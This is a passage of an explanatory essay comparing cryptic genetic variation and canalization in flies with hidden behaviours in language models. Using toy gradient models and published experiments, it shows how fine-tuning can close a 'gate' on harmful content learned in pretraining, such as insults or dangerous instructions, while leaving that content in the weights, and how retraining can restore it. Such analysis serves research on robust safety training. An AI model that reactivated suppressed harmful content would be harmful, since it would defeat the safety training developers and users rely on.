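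A genetic cause is still possible. The drug results show that chromatin affects whether the outgrowths appear, but the drugs could also suppress a trait with a genetic cause. The strain also wasn't perfectly uniform. Sollars and colleagues relied on an estimate, from a similar strain, of at most one single-letter DNA difference per 21,000 letters, which allows several thousand differences across the roughly 120 million letters of the fly genome then sequenced. They thought this was too few to account for the response, but did not sequence the selected flies to check.

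In *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations*, Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues (2025) used four inbred lines descended from wild flies and a population they made by interbreeding them. They heated pupae to 40 °C for four hours and selected for extra wing veins. The mixed population assimilated the trait, with extra veins persisting in unheated flies from the eighth generation. Only one of the inbred lines, D907, did the same. Another, D208, never did, and the remaining two died out after three generations of heat.

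Sabarís and colleagues sequenced the flies and found that D907 had started with 3.9 times as much standing variation as D208. Most of the differences that responded to selection lay in one large region of a single chromosome. About 30% of the original D907 chromosomes had this region in reversed order. A reversed stretch rarely exchanges material with a normal one, so inbreeding had failed to make the line uniform there. Selection eliminated the reversed version and left all the flies with a less active form of the gene *Cad96Ca* that contained a transposon. Other flies also developed extra veins when the researchers reduced this gene's activity. The Hsp90 gene was also less active in the selected D907 flies.

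The response in D907 therefore came from alleles already present in a line that looked uniform. The researchers found no new transposon insertion that had become common in the selected lines. Selection for extra veins also worked on D907 flies that had never been heated, so the alleles had some visible effect under ordinary conditions.

Sabarís and colleagues argue from these results that stress-induced genetic or epigenetic change is not the main cause of assimilation. They seem to be right about their own flies, though they ran the D907 selection only once and the comparison with D208 used only one line of each kind. They did not retest the strain that Sollars and colleagues used, and that earlier work involved a different trait and a different stress. A leftover allele is now a more plausible explanation for the eye outgrowths than it was in 2003, but nobody has shown that the strain carried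 one.

Even if the epigenetic account is correct, selection still needed a population whose members differed in something heritable. Sollars and colleagues could select only because six flies had outgrowths and several hundred did not, and because offspring resembled their parents in this respect. On that account, the drug created the heritable differences, which were in chromatin instead of DNA.

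### What one network has

Copies of one parameter vector differ in nothing heritable. With the weights as genotype, $V_G$ is exactly zero, and more reliably so than in any inbred fly. The model's behaviour still varies, for two reasons. It responds differently to different inputs, and its answers to the same input can differ because the network outputs probabilities and a program then draws each next piece of text at random. For any numerical feature $y$ of the output, such as how insulting it is,

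$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \operatorname{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, \theta]\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\big(\operatorname{Var}[y \mid x, \theta]\big)$$

The first term is variation between inputs $x$, and the second is variation between random draws for the same input. The weights $\theta$ are the same throughout, so both terms belong to $V_E$ in the biological formula.

The closest biological counterpart of hidden behaviour in one model is therefore plasticity, which Paaby and Gibson define as the capacity to develop different but predictable forms under different conditions, as the castes of social insects do. A model's harmful answer to a strange prompt resembles a form that a genotype would develop in an environment where nobody has yet raised it. Such a form may be drastic and unwelcome, and ordinary tests will miss it. But it isn't cryptic genetic variation, so some conclusions that hold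 for flies don't apply to a single model.

Failures are distributed differently among flies and among copies of a model. In Rutherford and Lindquist's crosses, low Hsp90 deformed only a few flies, apparently because of the alleles they carried. If a prompt makes a model misbehave in 2% of its answers, it will have the same effect on every copy with the same settings, because no copy is resistant. Testing one copy is therefore more informative than testing one fly.

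The slow build-up of cryptic alleles in a population cannot explain a hidden behaviour in a single set of weights, so the network version of premise 1 needs a separate explanation of how training produced the behaviour and left it in place.

Random sampling comes closer to a stock of variants. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) compares models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt independently shows a behaviour with probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once is $1-(1-p)^k$. For $p = 0.01$, this is 1% with one attempt and about 63% with a hundred. So a behaviour can be absent from a short test and still appear regularly among many users, without any disturbance.

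These random differences also matter to training in a way that accidental differences among identical flies do not matter to breeding. If reinforcement learning rewards an answer that began as a lucky draw, later versions of the model can inherit the tendency to give it. In a simplified case, let one adjustable number $s$ set the probability of a behaviour through $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and let the behaviour earn $r$ more reward than its absence. The slope of the expected reward is then

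$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}[R] = p(1-p)\,r$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of an event with probability $p$, so the formula has the same form as Lande's equation, with variance among answers in place of variance among genotypes. A disturbance that raised $p$ from 0.001 to 0.5 would increase this factor about 250-fold, much as release increased the variance in the example with five genotypes. A real network's weights affect many behaviours at once, so its response would follow the formula less closely.

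Training doesn't always need even this much variation. If developers supply examples of the answers they want, the gradient gives a direction for every weight, although no other version of the model exists. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) points out that Lande's equation and most learning rules both multiply a force that favours improvement by a metric. In natural selection the metric is the population's own covariance matrix, the many-trait version of variance. In machine learning, people choose it. For basic gradient descent it is the step size $\eta$, which remains positive when there is only one model. A single parameter vector can therefore respond to training, whereas a population without genetic variance cannot respond to selection. The missing variance doesn't make a model's behaviour harder to change, but it does remove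 the biological reason for expecting the change. Whether a released behaviour lasts then depends on what the later training rewards.

### Do models form populations after all?

In practice, developers produce many different parameter vectors. They start runs from different random seeds, save many checkpoints (copies of the weights at different points in a run), fine-tune one base model for many purposes and merge the results. Some now train language models with evolutionary methods. For the differences between these parameter vectors to play the part of cryptic genetic variation in the full argument, they would have to exist before the disturbance that reveals them, later models would have to inherit them, and somebody would have to select among them.

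| Models compared | Differences exist beforehand? | Later models inherit them? | Anyone selects among them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs from different random seeds | Yes | Only if someone continues or merges the runs | Sometimes, by keeping the best run |
| Checkpoints of one run | Yes | Yes, along a single line of descent | Sometimes, by keeping the best checkpoint |
| Fine-tuned descendants of one base model | Yes, but not in what all of them took from the base | Yes, if someone trains them further | Informally, as people build on some and not others |
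| Merged models | Yes, in the parents | Yes, usually as a blend | Yes, in evolutionary merging |
| Evolution strategies | No, the method creates them at each step | Only through a weighted sum | By weighting, without survivors |

Models trained from different seeds fit the definition of cryptic variation best, since they can score alike and still work differently inside. If a developer gave ten such models the same strange prompt, their behaviour might vary much more than usual, as in the example with five genotypes. This test could help developers find prompts on which behaviour is unsettled. But a company that deploys only the best of the ten is again relying on one parameter vector.

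Unlike separate runs, checkpoints from one run are related by descent, but each develops from the one before it, so they are more like a line of ancestors than a population of contemporaries. In population-based training, several networks learn side by side, and the training program regularly replaces the weaker ones with copies of the stronger ones that have altered hyperparameters. This combines existing variation, inheritance and selection, but the copying also removes much of the variation because each copy starts with the same weights as its source.

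A family of fine-tuned models looks more like a biological population, with a common ancestor and many living descendants. But the behaviours that worry people are supposed to come from pretraining, and if the base model had such a behaviour, all its descendants may have inherited it, like an allele carried by every animal in a species. In the example, every member would then have $g = 2$, so a disturbance would move them all together and the variance would stay at zero. The models may still differ in how thoroughly fine-tuning has hidden the behaviour, which corresponds to differences in $b$.

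In *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) subtracts a base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned version. Under standard assumptions, the resulting vector approximates a negative gradient of the loss on the fine-tuning task. Differences between models fine-tuned from the same base therefore largely reflect what their developers trained them to do, unlike neutral mutations, which accumulate unnoticed.

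Merging is the strongest case for the objection, because it combines parents that already differed. Crisostomi covers merging both for models trained from different starting weights and for models fine-tuned from one base. When the starting weights differ, a procedure first aligns corresponding neurons across the whole group so that the weights can be meaningfully averaged. In evolutionary merging, a program tries many recipes for combining the parents, scores the resulting models and uses the better recipes to propose new ones. Crisostomi's version reduces the computation needed for scoring by up to 50 times, and one of its uses was to transfer mathematical skill from one language to another. All three conditions hold here, so a merged model might in principle show a behaviour that neither parent shows, just as crosses between fly strains can expose hidden alleles.

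Merging models, however, usually averages the parents' weights, whereas a fly passes on each allele whole. An allele hidden for ten generations can therefore reappear with its full effect. If random pairs from the population with values from $-2$ to $2$ had offspring halfway between them, the variance would fall from 2 to 1 in one generation and to 0.5 in the next. Repeated averaging would soon remove the differences between models unless new training replenished them. A search over merging recipes can avoid equal averaging, but it selects for scores on chosen tests and usually still produces a single merged model.

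Evolution strategies sound most like biology and fit the premise least. The method starts from one parent vector $\theta$ and creates $N$ offspring $\theta + \sigma\epsilon_n$, where each $\epsilon_n$ is a list of random numbers and $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes. It scores the offspring, standardises the scores to $\hat r_n$, and moves the parent in the direction of the weighted sum:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \hat r_n\,\epsilon_n$$

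where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports strong results from this kind of search in language models with billions of weights, and a population of 30 can be enough for fine-tuning, according to *Beyond the Best Guess*. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) finds that pretraining needs much larger populations. The approach is useful where a score depends on several outputs together. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses it to train a model on the relation between its answer to a question and its separate answer about whether it knows.

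The perturbation creates the offspring, so they correspond to new mutants. The program discards all of them after each step, and the parent's next version need not resemble any of them. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) fine-tuned models on two kinds of number puzzle and examined 300 offspring of various perturbation sizes at regular points in training. With large perturbations, almost none of the offspring scored better than their parent, yet training with perturbations of that size still improved the model. A breeder who kept only animals better than their parents would have had almost none to breed from. The method can still improve the model because it uses the score differences among all the offspring, including bad ones, to estimate which way to move a single parameter vector.

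## What random changes do to genes and to weights

Mutations randomly alter genes in every generation, and training adds random variation to a network's weights because each step uses a different random batch of examples. Canalization in the strict sense also requires evolution or training to favour organisms or networks that such changes hardly affect. Biologists have long argued over whether selection does this, and mathematicians have asked a similar question about gradient descent.

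### Why selection for genetic canalization is weak

A gene that buffers a trait against mutations helps only the animals that carry a harmful mutation. Suppose such mutations arise in a fraction $U$ of offspring each generation, and each lowers its carrier's reproductive success by a fraction $s$. Selection removes carriers at rate $s$, so their share of the population settles near $U/s$. The average loss across the population is then

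$$\frac{U}{s}\cdot s = U$$

Even a perfect buffer would therefore gain only about $U$, however harmful the mutations are. Severe mutations harm each carrier more, but selection keeps the carriers correspondingly rare. *Evolution and Detection of Genetic Robustness* (de Visser, Hermisson and colleagues, 2003) uses this to explain why Wagner, Booth and Bagheri-Chaichian (1997) found that stronger selection for a constant trait does little or nothing to favour genes that buffer it.

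If the mutation rate $U$ were one in 100,000 for a single gene, a buffer for that gene would raise reproductive success by at most one part in 100,000. Chance would outweigh an advantage that small unless the population had more than about $1/U$, or 100,000, members. Critics used the same argument against Ronald Fisher's 1928 proposal that selection had made normal alleles dominant because dominance masks mutant ones. Selection could more easily favor a chaperone, because it buffers many genes and their mutation rates add up.

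The advantage of a buffering allele also depends on how the population reproduces. In a sexual population, the allele keeps entering new combinations of genes and is beneficial whenever one of them includes a harmful mutation. In a clonal population, it stays with the genome in which it arose. If that genome has no harmful mutations, buffering has no direct benefit, and the allele gains an advantage only when its mutant descendants survive long enough to mutate back.

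Rünneburger and Le Rouzic (2016), in *Why and how genetic canalization evolves in gene regulatory networks*, simulated 5,000 individuals for 10,000 generations. Each had six genes that regulated one another, and selection held two of them at half of full activity. At the end, a random mutation shifted the activity of these two genes by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.004 for the four genes that selection left alone, so the traits under selection were less canalized. When selection favoured no activity or full activity, the genes became very robust. Activity in the model follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends, which probably explains part of this difference. More frequent and larger mutations increased canalization the most, as the theory predicts.

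Genetic canalization could also be a by-product of protection against the environment. De Visser and colleagues cite estimates that one generation of new mutations adds only a thousandth to a hundredth as much variance to a trait as the environment does. A mechanism that steadies development in hot or cold weather is useful to nearly every animal, and it could also dampen the effects of mutations without selection favouring that. In a computer study by Ancel and Fontana, RNA molecules whose shapes withstood changes in temperature also withstood mutations. Hsp90 is consistent with this account, since it protects cells from heat. But a mechanism need not work against every disturbance. For example, wing asymmetry was unchanged in flies with mutant Hsp90. If the by-product account is right, flies are canalized in the strict sense against heat but only buffered against mutations.

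### Why a lone wanderer does not become robust

Populations can also become robust to mutations without a special buffering gene. *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen, 1999) considers a neutral network, which is a set of equally fit genotypes linked by single mutations. Most mutations are harmless to a genotype with many neighbours in the set, but greatly reduce the fitness of one with few.

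The smallest useful example has three genotypes in a row, A–B–C, and every other mutation is fatal. B has two harmless neighbours, while A and C have one each. In a large population, A and C lose more offspring to fatal mutations than B does, so B's descendants become more common. The population settles at about 29% A, 41% B and 29% C, and its members have $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ harmless neighbours on average. In general, this average equals the largest eigenvalue of the table showing which genotypes are neighbours.

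A very small population behaves differently. If its size $N$ times the mutation rate $\mu$ is far below 1, all its members nearly always share one genotype. When an occasional mutant appears, the population keeps its genotype if the mutation is fatal. If the mutation is harmless, the mutant has a $1/N$ chance of replacing everyone else. Van Nimwegen and colleagues compare this to a blind ant that picks a direction at random and stays put when the way is blocked. The population spends a third of its time at each of A, B and C, so its average is $4/3 \approx 1.33$. It visits robust genotypes no more often than fragile ones because no competing lineage takes over when its mutants die.

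They tested the theory on simulated RNA molecules 18 letters long, using a linked set of 51,028 sequences that fold into a chosen shape. Each sequence has 54 possible single-letter changes, of which 12.0 on average preserve the shape. The theory predicted that a large population would gather on sequences where an average of 15.7 changes preserve it, and the simulated populations did so whether they started from robust or fragile sequences. The populations reached the full 15.7 only when $N\mu$ was about 500. *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007) applied the theory to laboratory experiments on proteins. It estimated that about 51% of single-letter changes would be harmless in a large population, which is more than the average over all working sequences.

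Gradient descent is not a random walk among equally good weight settings. If it were, training would not tend toward robust settings, because a run normally has only one parameter vector.

### How noise can flatten a single solution

Near a minimum, the loss surface resembles a bowl. The Hessian $H$, a table of second derivatives, describes how steeply the sides curve, and its trace, $\operatorname{tr} H$, adds up the curvature along every weight. If someone adds an independent random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each weight, the loss rises on average by about

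$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 \operatorname{tr} H$$

A minimum with a small trace is called flat. At a flat minimum, small random changes in the weights have little effect on the loss, much as new mutations have little effect on a trait with a small $V_M$.

For example, a network with two weights might output $w_1 w_2 x$ for input $x$ and be trained to output 1 when $x = 1$. Its loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1w_2-1)^2$, which is zero whenever the product of the weights is 1. At these solutions, the trace of the Hessian is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which is 2 at $(1, 1)$ and about 100 at $(10, 0.1)$. Random changes with $\sigma = 0.01$ raise the average loss by 0.0001 at the first point and by 0.005 at the second.

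Now suppose the training program adds a small random error to the desired output before every step, a technique known as label noise. Let $r$ be the network's output minus this noisy target. A gradient step replaces $w_1$ by $w_1 - \eta r w_2$ and $w_2$ by $w_2 - \eta r w_1$. Squaring and subtracting gives

$$(w_1^2 - w_2^2)_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta^2r^2)\,(w_1^2 - w_2^2)_{\text{old}}$$

Each small noisy step brings the two weights closer in size, whatever the sign of $r$, while gradient descent keeps their product near 1. The network therefore drifts along the line of perfect solutions towards $(1,1)$, the flattest of them. Without label noise, $r$ is zero at every perfect solution, so the network stays at the first one it reaches.

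Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, proved a general version for smooth networks that start close to a perfect fit. (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on random batches.) They showed that training with label noise comes close to a point where the slope of $L(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta)$ is almost zero. For small steps, the penalty $R$ is about a quarter of $\operatorname{tr} H$. Its strength is $\lambda = \eta\tau^2/B$, where $\tau$ is the size of the label noise and $B$ is the batch size, so larger steps and smaller batches push harder towards flat regions. A single parameter vector is enough because the effect of each noisy step depends on the local curvature, whereas the blind ant's movement depends only on whether its way is open or blocked.

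Ordinary training does not always have this effect. Damian and colleagues note that SGD without label noise stays stuck if it starts at a poor solution with zero loss, because the gradient there is zero for every batch. *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023) compares SGD with and without label noise on models that multiply several tables of numbers together. With label noise, SGD found flatter solutions that did much better on new data. Language models never fit their pretraining text perfectly, because the next word is not always predictable, so their batches keep supplying noise. It is plausible that this noise pushes them towards flatter solutions, but a theorem about networks near a perfect fit does not prove it.

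Even when training finds a flat minimum, the flatness guarantees only that small random changes to the weights will, on average, raise the training loss only slightly. Fine-tuning follows a gradient rather than changing the weights at random, so it may still raise that loss a lot. Flatness also gives no information about how the network behaves on inputs outside the training data. In the two-weight example, the networks at $(1,1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ give the same answer to every possible input, so any hidden behaviour in one is also in the other, even though the first is fifty times flatter.

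### Two networks that draw the same skull

The loss measures how much worse a disturbed network performs, but not how its behavior changes. The picture-drawing networks in *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* are more informative about that. They came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors looked at 15 images at a time and chose parents for the next generation. The site then mutated the networks that drew the chosen images, changing weights at random and occasionally adding neurons or connections. There was no target image. The study calls a network canalized if some kinds of change have become difficult and others easy. Its example is human legs, which vary in length from person to person but nearly always match on the same person.

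In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same skull, one evolved on Picbreeder and the other trained by gradient descent. They rewrote the evolved network as a stack of ordinary layers without changing its calculation, then trained a network of the same design from random weights for 100,000 steps to reproduce the image. The two skulls looked identical. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the researchers could also draw every internal neuron's response as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, whereas in the trained network the two halves did not match until the final layer.

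The researchers next varied one weight at a time. Changing one weight in the evolved network opened and closed the skull's mouth, changing another made it wink, and most changes kept the face symmetrical. Changing weights in the trained network distorted the image in ways that had no obvious meaning. Networks that drew a butterfly and an apple gave similar results, and a single weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem from side to side. Because useful changes might involve several weights at once, the researchers also varied groups of weights in random directions, and they found the same contrast.

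Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts do the same job, such as drawing the two halves of a face, and entangled because a change meant for one feature also affects others. They suspect that language models have the same problem. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but gave a wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right, but they point out that it might have learned one general way to add or covered more cases separately. Correct answers alone can't show which, because the trained network also produced the right image of a skull despite its fractured organisation.

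The comparison is striking, but it covers only three images and small networks that each draw one picture. The researchers published all the weight changes but chose which ones to print in the paper, and readers judge by eye which are meaningful. An opening mouth might alter as many pixels as a distortion does, so the comparison shows that the evolved networks change in a more orderly way, but not that they change less, which is what a small $V_M$ would mean. Training also used every pixel at every step, without batch or label noise, so the experiment did not test the kind of training known to favour flat solutions.

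It also does not show that using mutation instead of gradients was the cause. In an earlier study by Woolley and Stanley, the algorithm behind Picbreeder evolved networks towards fixed target images without human choices, and these networks had more neurons and connections than the Picbreeder networks for the same images. Kumar and colleagues therefore suggest that the open-ended search may matter more than the algorithm. The skull's ancestors acquired symmetry between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before any of them looked like a skull, and later networks inherited it. People were also choosing among freshly mutated offspring, so a network whose mutations usually ruined the image would have given them little to choose from. In theory, robustness evolves most readily under such frequent, large mutations.

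### Random changes to a pretrained language model

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made random changes to much larger networks, language models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights. They added random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.005 to all the weights and scored the altered copies on various tasks. For a task with score $S$, they define the solution density as

$$\delta(m) = \Pr\big[S(\theta+\epsilon) \ge S(\theta) + m\big]$$

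The density is the chance that a random change $\epsilon$ to the weights improves the score by at least $m$. It was very low for small models and rose steadily with size. However, the models did not receive equal disturbances, because random changes of the same size per weight move a larger model farther in total. A model with 32 billion weights moves about eight times as far as one with 0.5 billion.

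Most of the improved copies were specialists. Gan and Isola tested 500 altered copies of each model on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. A copy that became better at mathematics might become worse at chemistry, and the larger the model, the less a copy's rank on one task predicted its rank on another. Flatness therefore also doesn't guarantee that behaviour stays the same, because a change that improves one task as much as it harms another leaves the average loss level.

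A small experiment by Gan and Isola suggests why this happens. They trained little networks to continue curves. When a network had been trained on waves, straight lines and several other shapes, copies with randomly altered weights continued a straight line in many different ways. When it had been trained on straight lines alone, nearly all the copies continued the line correctly. In untrained networks, small random changes made hardly any difference. The variety of behavior near the trained weights therefore seems to come from the variety of the training data.

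Gan and Isola used these specialists in a method that makes up to 5,000 altered copies, keeps the best 50 or so and combines their answers by vote. With the same amount of training computation, the method mostly matched or beat standard fine-tuning methods. Some of the gains were superficial. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, one model of 3 billion weights gained 19.0 percentage points because the altered copies put answers in the format the scoring program required. It gained another 12.3 points by solving problems it had previously got wrong. Gan and Isola considered whether developers had deliberately trained the models in a way that lowered their scores, so that random changes merely undid the damage. They think not, because the method also improved OLMo 3, whose training data and methods are public and include nothing designed to lower scores.

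### Variability without variation

Gan and Isola suggest regarding pretrained weights as a distribution of models that already contains the specialists. That may be useful for designing algorithms, but in genetic terms the neighbourhood is variability and not variation. No specialist exists until someone draws the random numbers and adds them to the weights. The quantity that their experiments explore is

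$$V_M = \operatorname{Var}_{\epsilon}\big[S(\theta+\epsilon)\big]$$

the variance that new random changes would produce. $V_G$ is still zero. The altered copies do vary, but only through new mutations, like the offspring in evolution strategies or flies in which impaired Hsp90 has activated transposons.

Choosing the best 50 copies is therefore selection among new mutants. Gan and Isola also trained a single model to imitate those 50, so the result was again one parameter vector. This training improved a model of 1.5 billion weights from 58.8% to 74.9% on the school mathematics problems, close to the 76.4% that the 50 copies achieved by voting.

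A canalized population of flies responds weakly to new mutations and carries many hidden genetic differences. A large language model has no such store of differences, and random changes to its weights strongly affect it on many tasks. The number of specialists near it in weight space therefore doesn't measure hidden variation. The specialists do show that a small change to the weights can noticeably alter what the model does, even if nothing was suppressing the new behaviour.

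Gan and Isola tested useful skills, so their results don't show how many of the nearby models are abusive or give dangerous advice. A developer could find out by running safety tests on both the model and randomly altered copies of it. If many copies misbehaved while their general performance hardly changed, the model's good behaviour would be fragile, however well the original scored.

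## Where hidden behaviour comes from and why training leaves it in place

Hidden behaviours can't build up in a single deployed model as cryptic alleles do in a population. If the model has a hidden behaviour, earlier training must usually have produced it and later training must have failed to remove it. Cryptic alleles have a different history, and this affects what traits or behaviours are likely to appear when an animal or a model is disturbed.

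### Mutations that selection barely affects

Cryptic alleles start as mutations, which arise whether or not they would ever be useful. Masel (2013), in *Q&A*, gives an example from yeast. A yeast cell builds a protein by reading its gene up to a stop signal, where a protein called Sup35 helps end the reading. Sup35 sometimes changes into a form that clumps together, leaving less of it in solution. The cell then occasionally reads past the stop signal and adds extra amino acids to the end of a protein. The DNA just past the signal determines which amino acids are added. Its exact sequence normally hardly matters, so mutations can build up there.

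Natural selection still removes some hidden variants, because a hidden variant usually has a very small effect. Selection works reliably on a variant that reduces reproductive success by more than about $1/N_e$, where $N_e$ is the effective population size (roughly, the number of individuals that breed). Below that threshold, whether a variant spreads depends on chance. Suppose $N_e$ is one million and hidden variants have a thousandth of their full effect. A variant that would be lethal at full effect then reduces reproductive success by one part in a thousand. This is a thousand times the threshold, so selection removes it. A variant that would reduce reproductive success by 0.05% at full effect now reduces it by one part in two million, which is half the threshold, so it can spread by chance.

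Masel adds that most mutations either destroy something or alter it slightly, with few in between. Selection therefore removes most of the destructive hidden variants and leaves the mild ones. *Cryptic Genetic Variation Is Enriched for Potential Adaptations* (Masel, 2006) had modelled this partial shielding and found that potentially useful variants come to make up a larger share of hidden variation than of variation that was never hidden. The advantage was much greater when an adaptation needed several changes at once. If selection cuts the share of destructive variants from a half to a tenth, for example, the share of three-variant combinations with no destructive variant rises from 12.5% to 73%.

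Selection can also favour a cryptic allele for an unrelated reason. *Role of Pleiotropy in the Evolution of a Cryptic Developmental Variation* traces hidden differences in *C. elegans* vulval development partly to a variant of the gene *nath-10*. The variant also changes how many sperm the worms make and how fast they lay eggs, and it gives them a strong competitive advantage in the laboratory. It may have spread because of these visible effects, and the hidden effect on the vulva may be a by-product.

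### Behaviour that training once rewarded

A language model learns to write insults during pretraining, because the text contains insults and predicting them better lowers the loss. Many training steps build up this skill, so the weights behind it work together, and the model can produce an insult that is grammatical and fits the conversation. A random mutation isn't built up in this way. A closer biological comparison is a disused organ, such as the eyes of an animal whose ancestors moved into a dark cave, because selection shaped the organ while it was still useful.

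A released behaviour can be more functional than the effects of a released mutation. Low Hsp90 gave Rutherford and Lindquist's flies deformed eyes and legs, not a working organ that their ancestors had lost. A model whose safety training fails may give accurate instructions for something dangerous, because pretraining rewarded accuracy.

Hidden behaviour is also better preserved than a disused organ. Once an organ no longer matters, selection stops removing the mutations that damage it, so the organ tends to degenerate. A model's weights, by contrast, change only when someone trains or edits the model.

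This account doesn't cover every unwanted behaviour. A model may respond to a strange input in a way it didn't learn from any text, and fine-tuning on a narrow task can itself cause misbehaviour elsewhere. But the model learned the behaviours in premise 1 during pretraining, so the remaining question is why fine-tuning would leave them in place.

### A gate and its content

A toy model shows one way in which this can happen. It is an illustration with two numbers, not a description of a real network. Let $h$ be the strength of some learned content, such as the ability to compose an insult, and let $s$ be a gate that sets how much of it reaches the output $y = sh$. Fine-tuning aims for an output of zero, so the loss is half the square of the output:

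$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(sh)^2$$

If the steps are very small, the weights follow a smooth path called gradient flow, on which each number changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -sh^2, \qquad \frac{dh}{dt} = -s^2h$$

The difference between the squares then stays constant:

$$\frac{d}{dt}(h^2 - s^2) = 2h(-s^2h) - 2s(-sh^2) = 0$$

Starting from $s=1$ and $h=3$, the difference $h^2 - s^2$ stays at 8 throughout. The output reaches zero because the gate closes ($s=0$), which leaves $h = \sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$, about 94% of the original content. This loss cannot remove the remaining content, because its slope with respect to $h$ contains the factor $s^2$, which is now zero.

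Starting from $s=3$ and $h=1$, the difference is $-8$, so the content now goes to zero while the gate stays open at 2.83. Both networks output 3 before fine-tuning and 0 afterwards, so testing their outputs can't distinguish the network that hid its content from the one that lost it. In this model, fine-tuning removes whichever of the two numbers starts smaller.

In the toy model, multiplying the loss by 100 makes both numbers change 100 times as fast along the same path, so a harsher penalty leaves the same content in place. Masel argues that selection removes the most harmful alleles even while they are nearly hidden. This has no counterpart in the toy model, where the most heavily penalised behaviour is no more likely to lose its content than a mildly penalised one.

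The two networks do behave differently when retrained, and the difference is easier to see if the content has several parts. Suppose the content is ten equal numbers $h_1, \dots, h_{10}$, one for each of ten inputs, and all pass through the same gate. The output for input $i$ is $sh_i$, and the loss is half the sum of the ten squared outputs. The sum of the ten squared content numbers then replaces $h^2$. If that sum is 9 and $s=1$, each output starts at 0.95. Fine-tuning closes the gate and leaves each content number at about 0.89.

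Retraining the network on the first input alone, with its old output of 0.95 as the target, reopens the gate to about 0.79. The other nine outputs return to 0.71, three-quarters of their old value, although the retraining never used them. In the network that started with the larger gate, fine-tuning has erased all ten content numbers, so the same retraining restores the first output and leaves the other nine at zero. So if retraining on a few examples restores much more than those examples cover, the model probably still had the content.

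### Weight decay, noise and shared use

Developers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the toy model this adds $-\lambda s$ and $-\lambda h$ to the rates of change of $s$ and $h$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. The difference $h^2 - s^2$ then shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2\lambda t}$, and once the gate has closed, the content halves every $0.69/\lambda$ units of time. With enough training, weight decay removes everything the loss does not maintain.

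The content may take a very long time to decay. With $s=1$ and $h=3$, the gate falls below 0.01 after about 0.57 units of time, but with $\lambda = 0.01$, the content needs about 69 units to halve, more than a hundred times as long. The contrast would be similar for plausible fine-tuning settings. With a step size of 0.00001 and a decay strength of 0.1, idle weights would shrink by only 1% in 10,000 steps.

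Noise can also erase content. The toy model is the two-weight network from the discussion of flat minima, with a target of 0 instead of 1. Label noise brought the two weights closer in size there, so here it would slowly shrink the content $h$ towards 0, the value of the closed gate $s$. The trace of the Hessian is $s^2 + h^2$ wherever the output is zero, so the flattest solution is $s = h = 0$.

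Shared use has the opposite effect. The knowledge that lets a model write an insult also helps it recognise abuse, summarise a quarrel or translate a novel. Suppose these other tasks work best when $h=3$, which adds $\tfrac{1}{2}k(h-3)^2$ to the loss, where $k$ measures their importance. The content can no longer go to zero, because that would worsen performance on those tasks. From either starting point, the gate closes and $h$ returns to 3. The worms' *nath-10* variant is similar, because selection could favour it for its visible effects on reproduction.

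| Version of the toy model | Gate $s$ at the end | Content $h$ at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at $s=1$, $h=3$ | 0 | 2.83 |
| Starts at $s=3$, $h=1$ | 2.83 | 0 |
| Starts at $s=1$, $h=3$, with weight decay | 0 | 0, but very slowly |
| Shared use, $k=1$, from either start | 0 | 3 |
| Shared use, $k=1$, with weight decay, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0 | 2.97 |

The last row is perhaps the most worrying for a developer, because weight decay barely weakens content that other tasks need. But the toy model has a gate only because its formula includes one, and a real network might not have a separate gate. Experiments are needed to find out whether fine-tuned models still contain what they no longer show.

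### Early experiments on fine-tuned models

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small networks on artificial tasks, so they knew which skills the networks had. In the main experiment, a network learned in pretraining to count how often a letter such as "a" occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count "b" instead, using strings that often contained exactly one more "b" than "a". The network could succeed on these strings by counting "a" as before and adding one.

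If pretraining had included little practice with "b", the fine-tuned network soon did badly at counting "a". Jain and colleagues then removed the neurons that most hindered the old task. When fine-tuning had used a small step size, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the network's ability to count "a". They also trained a linear probe, a simple formula that reads information from a network's internal activations, which could often still recover the number of "a"s. They call the small change added by fine-tuning a "wrapper" around the old skill.

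They then retrained the networks to count "a". Networks with plenty of earlier practice at "b" relearned it in 100 to 1,000 steps, while those with little practice took about 3,000. A comparison network that had learned to count "b" in pretraining needed about 4,500 steps and a larger step size. Having once known the task therefore helped a lot in some conditions and modestly in others.

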